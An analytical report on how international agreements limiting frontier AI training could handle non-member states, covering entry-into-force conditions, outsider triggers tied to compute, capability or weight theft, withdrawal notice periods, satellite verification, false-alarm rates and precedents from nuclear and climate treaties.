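# Escape clauses in AI agreements: how members could respond when an outsider advances

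## What the three clauses do and where AI agreements stand

An escape clause in a treaty releases a state from some or all of its obligations when circumstances change. In agreements to limit artificial intelligence (AI), the change governments worry about most is an advance by a state that never accepted the limits.

Suppose the United States halts its largest training runs, the long computations that produce new AI models, and China carries on. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If both countries stopped and nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the paper estimates that the next closest developer would catch up, probably in a couple of years. These are rough figures from late 2025, but whatever the exact timing,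 the states that stopped lose their lead and the state that carried on faces no penalty. A government that foresees this has a reason not to join an agreement, and one that has already joined has a reason to leave at the first alarming report.

Here, a member is a state that the agreement binds (lawyers say "party"), and an outsider is a state that never joined or has left. Drafters can address outsiders through a clause that applies before the treaty binds anyone, while it is in force, or when a member wants to leave.

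The earliest protection is an entry-into-force condition, which lists the states that must ratify a treaty before its limits apply to any member. States usually join a treaty in two steps. A government first signs the text, which signals that it intends to join but does not yet subject it to the limits. It then ratifies the treaty, giving its formal consent to be bound, often after a vote at home. In the United States, the president needs the approval of two thirds of the Senate. If the list names both the United States and China, neither is bound by the limits until both have ratified. But any state on the list can keep the treaty from taking effect by not ratifying it.

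Once the treaty is in force, an outsider trigger can change what members may do. The trigger is a defined act or capability of an outsider, such as a training run above a stated size. It can lead to a suspension, in which members pause some or all of their obligations while the treaty itself continues, or to a matched increase, which loosens the limit only as far as the outsider has gone. The naval treaties of the 1930s had a provision of this kind, which diplomats called an escalator clause.

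The last clause, withdrawal, is usually modeled on the supreme-interests clause of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. A state may leave when it decides that extraordinary events have jeopardized its supreme interests, but it must announce its decision in advance. The notice period is the time between that announcement and the end of the state's obligations. The departing state judges the danger for itself, whereas drafters can tie a trigger to a test that all members accepted beforehand.

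All of these provisions make joining less dangerous, but they also give a reluctant member a lawful way to stop complying. Which effect is larger depends largely on the wording.

### The MIRI draft

Few texts on AI are detailed enough to test such wording against. One is a model agreement, the MIRI draft for short, which Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They wrote it for the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that regards advanced AI as a threat to human survival. The draft aims to prevent anyone from building artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks, until developers can do so safely. Scher and colleagues think that could take decades. No government has adopted the draft, and they concede that the political will for it does not yet exist.

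The United States and China would lead the coalition, and other countries would join later. MIRI's *Summary* describes two main bodies, an Executive Council and a Coalition Technical Body. The Council, which at first consists only of the two leading powers, makes decisions unanimously. The technical body tracks chips, monitors training and updates the technical limits, but Council members can veto its decisions. In an emergency, its director-general can change key thresholds for up to thirty days without the Council's approval. A matched increase made through these bodies would therefore last only if both the United States and China accepted it, even if just one of them felt threatened by the outsider.

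The central rule is a compute limit, a cap on the computation that a developer may use to train a model. The unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single arithmetic step such as one multiplication. Under the draft:

| Training run | Rule for members |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP | Approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
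| Post-training (further training of an existing model) above 10²³ FLOP | Prohibited |

For runs in the monitored band, MIRI specifies that American and Chinese inspectors on site must both approve.

The prohibition starts well below the scale at which developers were already training models when the draft appeared. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, was trained with about 4×10²⁴ FLOP and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B with about 5×10²⁴, both several times the limit. MIRI cites an estimate that about 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, starting with OpenAI's GPT-4 in 2023. Members could keep using existing models but could not train new ones above the limit. Scher and colleagues set the limit low because nobody knows what scale of training produces dangerous capabilities, and because better algorithms and data make a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP more capable every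 year.

An outsider could exceed the members' limit of 10²⁴ FLOP by repeating a training run from 2023. If drafters set the outsider trigger at the same level, and even one state with a capable AI industry stayed out, the trigger would probably go off soon after the treaty began.

Compute appeals to drafters because the hardware is hard to hide. Frontier training, the training of the most capable models, takes thousands of specialized, expensive chips from a narrow supply chain. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese firm TSMC makes them on machines that only the Dutch firm ASML builds. Under the MIRI draft, members would move every cluster larger than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 chips into facilities that the technical body can monitor. A cluster of 16 H100s cost very roughly $500,000 in 2025 and is about what a well-funded university laboratory owns. A rough calculation shows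 why the limit is so low. One H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second in a number format common in training. At 40 percent of that rate, 16 H100s would need about eighteen days to reach the monitoring threshold and about five years to reach the prohibited one.

New chips would come under control at the factory. To find the chips already in circulation, Scher and colleagues propose that governments combine supply-chain records, mandatory reporting, power-consumption data, intelligence work and whistleblower tips. These measures are all forms of verification, which lets members check that the others are keeping their promises. The draft also restricts research into more efficient training methods, because they would let a developer reach the same capability with less computation and stay under the cap.

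The cap and the verification do not apply to an outsider as they do to members. A state that has not joined has not agreed to admit inspectors, so members have to learn about its training runs from intelligence, public sources and the chip trade. An outsider could also advance without a training run that exceeds a compute threshold, by stealing model weights or downloading weights that a company has published. Weights are the very large set of numbers that make up a trained model, and whoever copies them has the model without paying for the computation used to train it.

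The draft deals with outsiders mainly through persuasion and pressure, with force as a last resort, and it lets a member withdraw on twelve months' notice.

### The diplomacy of September to December 2026

In early December 2026, no agreement limiting frontier AI training was in force. For AI, the three clauses existed only in drafts and proposals.

President Donald Trump and President Xi Jinping agreed in Washington in late September to hold a dialogue on AI. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' accounts. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using Trump's preferred name for AI, while China's State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". In both accounts, the two sides will exchange views on risks and benefits and set up a channel for communicating about incidents.

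Neither text defines an incident. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that it was unclear which events would justify using the channel or what each side would have to report. A commentary in an Indian newspaper, The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), contrasted the channel with the Moscow–Washington hotline of 1963, which worked because both governments knew what a nuclear incident looked like. Anyone drafting an outsider trigger would face the same problem. The two governments have not agreed on which accidents justify a call, so they are some way from agreeing on which foreign training run should release them from a treaty.

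US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who had worked on the channel with Chinese officials, described its scope in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, and he warned against illusions about their differences. He did not promise to slow AI development, and ChinaTechNews.com's *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) likewise describes a dialogue without such a commitment.

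Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day Trump told reporters that they would establish "joint guardrails" on AI. This was a change of tone, as he had argued that regulation would help China. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that nobody explained what the guardrails would contain, when the two countries would negotiate them or how they would apply them.

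The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent as saying that both leaders want a human involved before any major military operation. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) reports a looser Chinese account, in which Xi spoke of preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control. According to VOA, no written statement from the talks includes the military understanding. Udinmwen (2026) found in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how it would work. A state can abandon an unwritten understanding like this without invoking any clause.

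The rivalry continued alongside the talks. On 16 November the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese firms rent in data centres abroad. After the summit, Bessent argued that American laboratories had to keep their lead. VOA reported that Trump has declared that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

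Beijing reacted coldly to talk of a slowdown in September, but it is unclear what it was refusing. On 12 September Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, called on developers to advance their models more slowly. Two days later a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, Guo Jiakun, answered that fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition would only disrupt global AI governance. In his remarks in Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026), he took no position on slowing down itself. Amodei's essay had also asked Washington to keep restricting chip sales to China, and an editorial in the state-run Global Times attacked it as a plan for containment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) reported. Beijing may object to any limit, or only to one that would preserve an American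 lead. The second objection leaves more room for a treaty, but export controls would then have to be part of the bargain. In the Los Angeles Times report, Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society asked what Chinese cooperation on safety would consist of if Washington wants it while restricting Chinese access to computing power.

Other governments asked for more. On 21 September, the president of the European Commission and leaders and ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore, signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They want companies to test models before release and give independent evaluators access, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also ask UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

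That last phrase is the closest thing to an outsider trigger in the diplomacy of these months. It is weak because the thresholds are undefined and crossing them leads only to a meeting. The signatories do not propose a cap on training, and The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* observed that they do not outright suggest a slowdown. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India among the absentees. France hosted its own initiative on 9 November. The first commitment in Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) is that policymakers, researchers and developers will build a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks.

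The governments most willing to discuss an institution are thus mostly not the ones whose companies lead the field. If the September signatories turned their call into a treaty with a compute limit, the two most important AI powers, the United States and China, would be outsiders from the first day. Requiring both countries to ratify the treaty before it entered into force would prevent that, but the treaty would then have no effect until they did.

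The latest steps are commitments by companies, and they do not oblige any state to limit anything. On 3 December US officials met six signatories of a White House accord on AI, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the year and to have minimum internal controls by 31 January 2027. The US and Chinese governments' next opportunity for talks is the G20 summit in Miami, which Cotidianul's *SUA nu îi invită pe șefii FMI și Băncii Mondiale* (2026) dates to 14 and 15 December. The Straits Times expected Trump and Xi to hold their fourth meeting of the year there.

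## Deciding which outsider advance counts and how much time it leaves

An outsider trigger has to specify which advance releases members from a limit, and it has to take effect while they can still respond. These requirements conflict. The earliest sign of an advance may be a building site, which proves little, but if members wait for a finished model, which is the best proof, they may be too late to respond.

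*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) argues that an agreement between rivals holds only while each country still has time to respond to a secret advance, and calls that time the country's response window. The paper applies this test to Plan A, a five-year pause proposed by the AI Futures Project. Members also need a response window against outsiders.

How much time members have to respond depends on how the outsider catches up. It can build its own computing cluster, find algorithms that need less computation, or steal the weights of a member's model.

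### Three ways to catch up

A large cluster usually takes more than a year to build. The research institute Epoch AI tracks the biggest American sites through satellite images and permits. According to its *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), these sites take between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach one gigawatt, roughly the electricity use of a million US homes.

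Smaller sites can be built much faster. xAI built its first Memphis cluster, Colossus 1, in 122 days. Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025) put its power at about 300 megawatts. xAI also had a head start because it moved into a closed Electrolux factory (Bisnow, *Musk's xAI Building Massive Memphis Data Center Hub At Record Speed*). Other firms took around 15 months to build large training clusters.

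Members could follow much of this by satellite. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* reconstructs the growth of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Workers began clearing land in October 2023. The first building was running by June 2025, which analysts inferred partly from the colored traces that turning fans leave on satellite images. By August 2026 the site had an estimated computing power equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. An observer who saw the clearing would have had twenty months' warning before the first building was running. But the workers cleared three zones at once, and only two later received the cooling equipment typical of AI, so the 2023 images could show that construction had begun but could not identify a training cluster.

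Small clusters are much harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, estimate that satellites reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. The image classifier behind that estimate recognized every site above this size and missed all four below it. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling like that on hospitals and supermarkets, and one with 100 fits into a twelve-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s that their owners have deliberately hidden.

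Whether that matters depends on the compute limit. At 40 percent of their peak speed, 1,000 H100s reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴ FLOP in about 29 days. Koopmanschap and Barten found three other proposals that state a prohibition, one at 10²⁵ FLOP and two at 10²⁷. The same arithmetic gives the cluster that an outsider would need to break each limit in a month:

| Limit on a training run | H100s needed to reach it in 29 days | Approximate power | Could satellites find the cluster? |
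|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP (MIRI draft) | 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Probably not |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Mostly, unless the owner hides it |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,000,000 | 1 gigawatt or more | Very probably |

The stricter the limit, the less members can see of an outsider that exceeds it. At a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, the outsider may not have to build anything, because many companies could get 1,000 H100s and some already own that many.

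Hiding a very large cluster is possible but awkward. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examined whether a state could put 100,000 H100s on the seabed. Power and cooling looked manageable, but repairs looked like a problem. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it logged 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Construction would also attract attention, since few shipyards can make the pressure hulls and only about 60 ships lay submarine cables. Teague and colleagues consider an underground site or a disguised factory on land more likely.

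The supply of chips is the main limit on building. MIRI wants members to deny outsiders AI chips and the machines for making them, and expects that nobody outside a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could produce state-of-the-art hardware. If China is the outsider, denial only slows it down. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimates that it already has access to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. But its own production is limited. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable high-bandwidth memory in 2028, its chip output would reach only about 11 percent of Nvidia's.

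Better algorithms let an outsider advance without new construction. MIRI thinks a state with few chips would need many years of research to cancel out the coalition's advantage in computing power, but its advances could become harder to detect sooner than that. Suppose, for illustration, that the computation needed for a given capability halves every year. After three years, a result that once took 10²⁴ FLOP takes an eighth of that, so producing it in a month requires 125 H100s instead of 1,000.

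Members can track an outsider's research through papers, hiring, researchers who move abroad and the performance of released models. MIRI warns that a few relocating specialists could give an outsider disproportionate help. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) catalogs 28 ways to check limits on research, some of them for finding covert projects. But the MIRI draft relies on interviews with researchers and on auditors inside laboratories, and both require the government's permission. If an outsider stops publishing and keeps its models to itself, members may not learn of a breakthrough until the outsider puts a finished model to use.

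Theft may be the fastest way for an outsider to advance. A model with a trillion parameters, each stored in two bytes, takes up two terabytes. An ordinary connection of one gigabit a second can carry that in about four and a half hours. Preparing the break-in may take much longer, and a careful thief would copy slowly to avoid notice, but the outsider needs only enough chips to run the model, with no construction or training run. The best evidence would be in the victim company's network records, but the company might discover the theft late or hesitate to admit it.

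A trigger that counts training computation misses the theft of model weights. Suppose a member's laboratory used 10²⁶ FLOP to train a model before the agreement began, and an outsider steals a copy of the weights. The outsider has done no training of its own. If it then uses 10²² FLOP to adapt the model, it has used one hundredth of the MIRI draft's limit, yet it has a model far beyond anything that members may now train. The theft alone brings the outsider level with the laboratory it stole from, and with enough chips it could use the stolen model as the starting point for a better one.

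### What the trigger should measure

Drafters could tie the trigger to the chips an outsider holds, to a training run above the limit, to the measured capability of its models, or to their deployment (release or use). In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026), ETH Zürich researcher Lennart Finke proposes testing whether a condition for loosening a limit is accurate, meaning that it captures the actual risk, and verifiable, meaning that all members can agree when it has been met. He had in mind conditions showing that AI has become safe enough to develop further, but a condition about outsiders has to pass the same tests, so they help to compare these four options.

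Finke also expects manipulation. Companies with money at stake will try to satisfy the condition whatever its purpose, and opponents of loosening may work just as hard to keep it from being met. When the condition is an outsider's advance, members have to watch both for an outsider that wants to conceal its advance and for a member that wants an excuse to loosen the limits.

| Trigger | Accuracy | What members can observe | How someone could manipulate it |
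|---|---|---|---|
| Chips held | Low: shows capacity but not its use, and misses theft and better algorithms | Large sites and part of the chip trade | The outsider hides or rents chips; a member picks the estimate that suits it |
| Training run above the limit | Medium: misses theft, and captures less as algorithms improve | Very little without inspectors | The outsider denies the run, or boasts of one that never took place |
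| Measured capability | High: covers all three routes | Much for released models, little for secret ones | The outsider makes a model underperform in tests, or trains it on the test questions |
| Deployment | Medium: shows real use, but late | Public products, rarely secret government use | The outsider postpones the release and uses the model internally |

Chip counts can be too uncertain to settle whether a trigger has been met. ChinaTalk's estimate, for example, has a central figure of 2.8 million H100-equivalents and a 90 percent range of 1.8 to 4.8 million. If a treaty set the trigger at 3 million, a member that wanted to keep the limits could cite the central figure, while one that wanted to escape them could cite the upper figure. The treaty would also have to define "held", because ChinaTalk includes computing power that Chinese companies use remotely through cloud services. Those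 chips may be in another country, and their owner can cut off access.

Training runs are even harder to establish. After DeepSeek released a preview of its V4 model in April 2026, outside analysts had to infer which chips it had used. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* drew on technical papers, supply-chain data and engineering estimates to judge whether the company had trained the model on Huawei hardware. It also assessed whether another firm, Meituan, could plausibly have trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic chips, as Meituan claimed. Both companies had published something about their work, whereas a secretive developer would leave less evidence. A treaty would also need an estimate of the total computation, not just the type of chip.

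Capability is the best measure because members fear what an outsider's model can do, such as breaking into power grids, whether that ability came from a huge cluster, a clever algorithm or a theft. But Finke notes that nobody has a specification of capability levels that a determined person couldn't game. Testers also need access to the model. They can examine one that the outsider sells or publishes, but not one it reserves for its army.

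Public deployment alone is a poor condition for releasing members from their obligations, because the developer may already have used the model internally for months, including for further AI research. Deployment is more useful as the point when members can first run their tests on the model.

A sensible draft would therefore let evidence about chips and construction trigger a review, but not release any member from the agreement's limits. Release would require evidence that the outsider has a model more capable than any the agreement allows members to train, ideally from tests that several members have repeated. The standard has to be relative because, as algorithms improve, ordinary models would exceed a fixed capability level set at signing within a few years.

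The agreement needs a separate provision for theft, since a stolen model may never appear in public. A laboratory's confirmed loss of weights could open the review, provided that the laboratory hands over its network records. Without that requirement, a member could let an old model leak, blame an outsider and claim release from the limits.

### Who certifies a crossing, and on what evidence

Proposals for AI agreements cover detection in much more detail than how to decide which outsider advances count and how much time they leave. Koopmanschap and Barten leave it to later research to decide what should trigger a response once someone has found a violation, and who should settle disputes about it.

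If each member decides for itself whether an outsider has crossed the threshold, the decision is quick, but the trigger adds little to a right to withdraw. If the members vote, political interests can affect the result. Under the MIRI draft, for example, the United States or China could veto a finding against a friendly outsider. Drafters could reverse the default, so that a finding by technical experts stands unless the Council unanimously rejects it within a short deadline. A single government could then no longer block a finding, although it could still try to influence the choice of experts.

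The experts would have a lot of public material. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests using records from data-centre suppliers, infrared images, news reports and social media posts to find hidden sites, especially when inspectors can follow up. The MIRI draft provides for inspections within 24 hours when credible concerns arise, but members cannot count on inspections in an outsider's territory.

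Satellite images can expose a false claim. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* compared a builder's announcements about a data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with pictures of the site. In April 2025 the builder reported that the steel structures were complete. An image from that month shows that workers had not laid all the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Counting equipment in images can also settle a dispute. Aerial photographs of Colossus 1 showed 35 gas turbines where xAI had permission for 15.

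*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that satellites are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others. Analysts can estimate a site's power from its cooling equipment, but Epoch AI cautions that the true cooling capacity could be half or twice its model's estimate. Its estimates were much closer where it could check them. Certifiers should therefore report a range. A central estimate above the threshold could justify a review, while releasing members from their obligations could require the whole range to be above it.

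Some of the strongest evidence will be secret. An informant in a laboratory or an intercepted message might prove things that satellite images cannot, but the government that has this evidence may refuse to share it because disclosure would expose the source. The other members would then have to take the word of a government that may want to be free of the limits.

There are partial remedies. An intelligence agency can pass on a location without explaining how it learned of it, and the experts can order commercial satellite images of the place. A few security-cleared officials from several countries can examine the material in private. A second member with its own intelligence service can also confirm the finding independently, which would be especially convincing if the two members were the United States and China.

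If none of this works, the treaty needs a default rule. The safer one lets a government use evidence nobody else has examined to open a review, but not to satisfy the trigger. A government that remains convinced could still exercise its right to withdraw, but it would face the political consequences. The drawback is that a real advance may go uncertified because the only proof is too sensitive to show.

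### Whether members can react in time

Finke gives the most explicit estimate of how long members can wait. He imagines an outsider that was far behind, has just acquired the chips for a training run at the limit and is starting to build a data centre. Members should be able to leave in time to stay ahead of it. He assumes that the limit roughly equals what one American data centre contributes to a frontier training run. The fastest planned build of a gigawatt-scale data centre takes 12 months, and the fastest completed build of a frontier data centre took about four. He therefore recommends four months' notice for withdrawal, which is short but not unheard of, at the 28th percentile of notice periods in a set of 86 international agreements.

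The twelve-month plan matches xAI's projection for Colossus 2, a gigawatt site, whereas the four-month build is very probably Colossus 1, a 300-megawatt site in an existing factory building. No one has built a gigawatt site in four months, so Finke's choice is cautious for an outsider that needs a gigawatt. He adds that builds could become shorter if the agreement restricts smaller data centres, and that members might not need to act as quickly if they could reliably predict or prevent an outsider's growth in computing power.

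Notice is only part of the delay, however. Members first have to detect the construction, and after the notice period they have to restart: bring clusters back into service, reassemble teams and train a model. The outsider, for its part, has to train a model once the building is ready. If all clocks start on the day construction begins, members respond in time when

detection + notice + restart ≤ build + training.

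If an outsider builds a site in four months and trains for two, close to the 54 days in Meta's log, it has its model after six months. If members detect the site two months in, halfway through the build, and immediately give four months' notice, the notice expires on the day the outsider finishes training. If members then need three months to restart, one for preparation and two for training, they have their own model after nine months, three months after the outsider.

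The table repeats the calculation for slower builds and for the twelve months' notice in the MIRI draft. The detection, training and restart times are illustrative and stay the same throughout.

| Outsider's build | Outsider's model ready after | Members' margin with 4 months' notice | Members' margin with 12 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months (as at Colossus 1) | 6 months | 3 months late | 11 months late |
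| 12 months (as planned for Colossus 2) | 14 months | 5 months early | 3 months late |
| 20 months (first building at Horinger) | 22 months | 13 months early | 5 months early |

Four months' notice is therefore short enough for members to respond in time to a gigawatt project built at today's fastest planned speed, but too long for a smaller cluster in an existing building. To respond on time in the four-month case, members could allow only one month's notice. Responding late need not be a disaster, because an outsider that trains at the limit only catches up with members. If members are three months late, they and the outsider would be roughly equal for three months before members could move ahead again. The delay does more harm if the outsider goes past the limit in the meantime.

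The delay in detection is the easiest to shorten. Low-resolution images of any place are available about every three days, weather permitting. Epoch AI assumes that a data centre normally starts operating about 150 days after it gets its roof, so an analyst who is already watching the site has around five months' warning. An outsider that moves into an old factory gives no such warning, because the roof is already there. Waiting for the chips to arrive leaves much less time. At Colossus 1, training started only 19 days after the first rack was delivered.

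The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images much better for monitoring known sites than for finding new ones. Members would need a list of suspect sites from customs data, power contracts or informants before images taken every three days could help them.

All of this assumes that the outsider still has something to build. Under a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, an outsider that already owns 1,000 H100s has nothing to build and can finish a training run of that size in a month. Members that take two months to detect the run are too late even if the treaty requires no notice period. Algorithmic progress has no construction date to count from, so the timing is uncertain for both the outsider and the members. An outsider that steals a member's model weights needs almost no time, so no notice period is short enough. Members can protect themselves against theft only by securing their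 weights beforehand.

They can also gain time by slowing the outsider. *Agreements Have a Clock* finds that the response window shrinks, but that the follower takes longer to catch up if its own research is cut or less technology spreads to it. Chip controls and a short notice period are therefore partly substitutes, and the weaker the controls, the less notice members can safely give each other.

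### How often the alarm would be false

Earlier warnings give members more time to respond but are wrong more often. A false alarm, which wrongly finds that an outsider has crossed the line, could release members from the limits without cause.

Suppose six capable states stay outside the agreement, and each has a 5 percent chance per year of setting off a false alarm. Both numbers are illustrative, since no AI agreement exists from which to measure them. Over five years, there are thirty chances for a false alarm. If the alarms are independent, the probability of having none is 0.95³⁰, or about 21 percent, so the probability of at least one is about 79 percent.

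A review that rejects nine in ten false alarms would lower the yearly chance of a false release to 0.5 percent per outsider. The probability of at least one false release in five years would then fall to 1 − 0.995³⁰, or about 14 percent. A trigger that acts on the first report, without review, would probably cause a false release in that time.

The weak assumption is that errors are independent. If the same agency watches all six outsiders with the same flawed method, its errors will tend to coincide. The chance of at least one false alarm in five years would then be lower than 79 percent, but several outsiders could appear to cross the line at once, which governments would find much harder to dismiss calmly. Similarly, the review catches nine errors in ten only if the reviewers use new evidence. Experts who re-examine the satellite images that caused the alarm may well repeat the mistake.

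A review also takes time and will sometimes reject a true alarm. If it lasts a month, members' margin against a twelve-month build shrinks from five months to four, which is still enough. Against a four-month build, they would be four months late instead of three. Drafters could let members prepare to restart during the review so that the two delays overlap, but an outsider may see those preparations as the start of a race.

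The number of outsiders matters as much as the quality of the review. If there are two outsiders instead of six and the 5 percent stays the same, the chance of at least one false alarm in five years is about 40 percent without a review and about 5 percent with one.

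## Setting the conditions for entry into force

When fewer capable states remain outside an agreement, its members have fewer alarms to judge. Drafters can limit the number of capable outsiders from the start through the entry-into-force condition.

Drafters can require a certain number of ratifications, name the states that must ratify, or require ratifying states to account for a certain share of the regulated activity. The NPT and the two main climate treaties each combine two of these conditions. A required number is easy to check, but states without large data centres could meet it. Naming states ensures that the treaty starts with the important ones, but lets each of them block it. A required share gives more weight to states with more of the activity without necessarily making any of them indispensable, but someone has to measure that activity.

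### Why states agree to wait for one another

The reasoning behind these conditions comes from environmental economics. A country that cuts its pollution pays the whole cost, while other countries get much of the benefit. Scott Barrett showed in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (1994) that a treaty without an outside enforcer tends to achieve little when many countries share the resource, because each does better if the others pay to protect it.

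A small example shows how a minimum changes the choice. Five identical states can each limit a harmful activity. Each state that does so gives all five, itself included, a benefit of 1 and bears a cost of 2.5. If all five act, each has a net gain of 5 − 2.5 = 2.5. A state that leaves the work to the other four gains 4, so every state would rather be the one outside.

Now suppose that the treaty binds nobody until all five have ratified. A state that stays out gets 0 instead of 4, because its absence also frees the others. Ratifying early costs it almost nothing, since the limits do not apply until the last state joins. Lower minimums work too, but with fewer members:

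| Ratifications required | States that join | Gain for each member | Gain for a state outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.5 | (no state outside) |

Once enough states have joined to meet the minimum, any further state does better by staying out, so the number that joins equals the minimum. A state that hopes to be the one left outside therefore has a reason to argue for a minimum of four, because it would gain 4 by staying out, compared with 2.5 if all five joined. In *Endogenous minimum participation in international environmental treaties*, Carraro, Marchiori and Oreffice (2009) let the countries in their model choose the minimum before deciding whether to join. Only some of the countries end up in the treaty, and losing any one of them would put it below the minimum.

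This result is theoretical. Almost all environmental treaties require a minimum level of participation, but *Endogenous Minimum Participation in International Environmental Agreements* (2015), which tested such rules in economic experiments, noted that little was known about how well they work.

A state that stays outside an AI treaty and keeps training larger models benefits from the safety the members provide. Unlike an outsider to a pollution treaty, it may also overtake them. If each outsider reduces every member's payoff by 2 in the example above, a treaty among four states leaves each member with 1.5 − 2 = −0.5. That is worse than no treaty, and only full participation is worthwhile. But this applies only to outsiders that could pull ahead. A state with no chips and no AI industry does not harm the members by staying out. A simple count of ratifications treats both kinds of state equally,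 so on its own it is a poor condition for an AI treaty's entry into force.

If a treaty cannot take effect until certain named states ratify it, each of them can ask for something in return for ratifying. The risk of failure also grows with the number of named states. If two states are named, and each independently has a 90 percent chance of ratifying within some period, the treaty has an 81 percent chance of taking effect in that period. With 44 named states, each 98 percent likely to ratify, the chance is only about 41 percent.

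### What earlier treaties required

| Treaty | Condition | Wait after the condition is met | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty of Tlatelolco (nuclear weapons in Latin America) | All states in the region, two protocols ratified by outside powers, and inspection agreements; each state could waive these for itself | None | Opened February 1967; in force for 11 states by April 1969 and for all 33 in October 2002 |
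| NPT | Three named states and 40 others | None | Opened July 1968; in force March 1970 |
| Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty | 44 named states | 180 days | Opened September 1996; not in force |
| Kyoto Protocol | 55 states, including industrialized states with 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990 | 90 days | Adopted December 1997; in force February 2005 |
| Paris Agreement | 55 states with 55% of world greenhouse gas emissions | 30 days | Adopted December 2015; in force November 2016 |

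The NPT required ratification by its three depositaries, the governments that keep the ratification documents, before it could enter into force. These were the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union. France and China already had nuclear weapons but did not join until 1992. If the negotiators had required all five nuclear powers to ratify, the treaty would have entered into force 22 years later than it did. They accepted that two nuclear-armed states would be outside the treaty so that it could start earlier. India, Israel and Pakistan have never joined.

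The Kyoto Protocol shows how one large state's refusal can give another a veto that nobody wrote into the treaty. The United States accounted for about 36 percent of the relevant emissions. After it rejected the protocol in 2001, the other states could still reach the 55 percent required for entry into force, but only with Russia, which had about 17 percent. Russia did not ratify until November 2004, after the European Union had agreed in May to terms for its entry into the World Trade Organization and President Vladimir Putin had promised to speed up ratification.

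No single state could block the Paris Agreement from taking effect. In the official list of emissions, China had about 20 percent and the United States about 18 percent, which left 62 percent for everyone else, enough to meet the 55 percent threshold without either of them. The agreement took effect in under eleven months, but ratification was also easy because each government sets its own target. An AI treaty with a fixed cap would require much more of states, so the speed of Paris is a poor guide to how fast they would ratify one.

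### Thirty years of waiting for the test ban

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty forbids all nuclear explosions. Its negotiators wanted every state that might build a bomb to join before the ban took effect, and they used a technical criterion to identify those states instead of arguing over intentions. The treaty text in the NPT Briefing Book's *Nuclear Weapon Testing Treaties* (2026) lists the members of the Geneva disarmament conference that appeared in two directories of nuclear reactors. Bangladesh, Colombia and Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) therefore received the same veto over the treaty's entry into force as the United States.

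The list also antagonized India, one of the states it was meant to bring in. Britain, Russia and China had insisted on a rule that included India, Pakistan and Israel. In 1996 India objected that the treaty made Indian ratification a condition for entry into force without India's consent, and it still has not signed.

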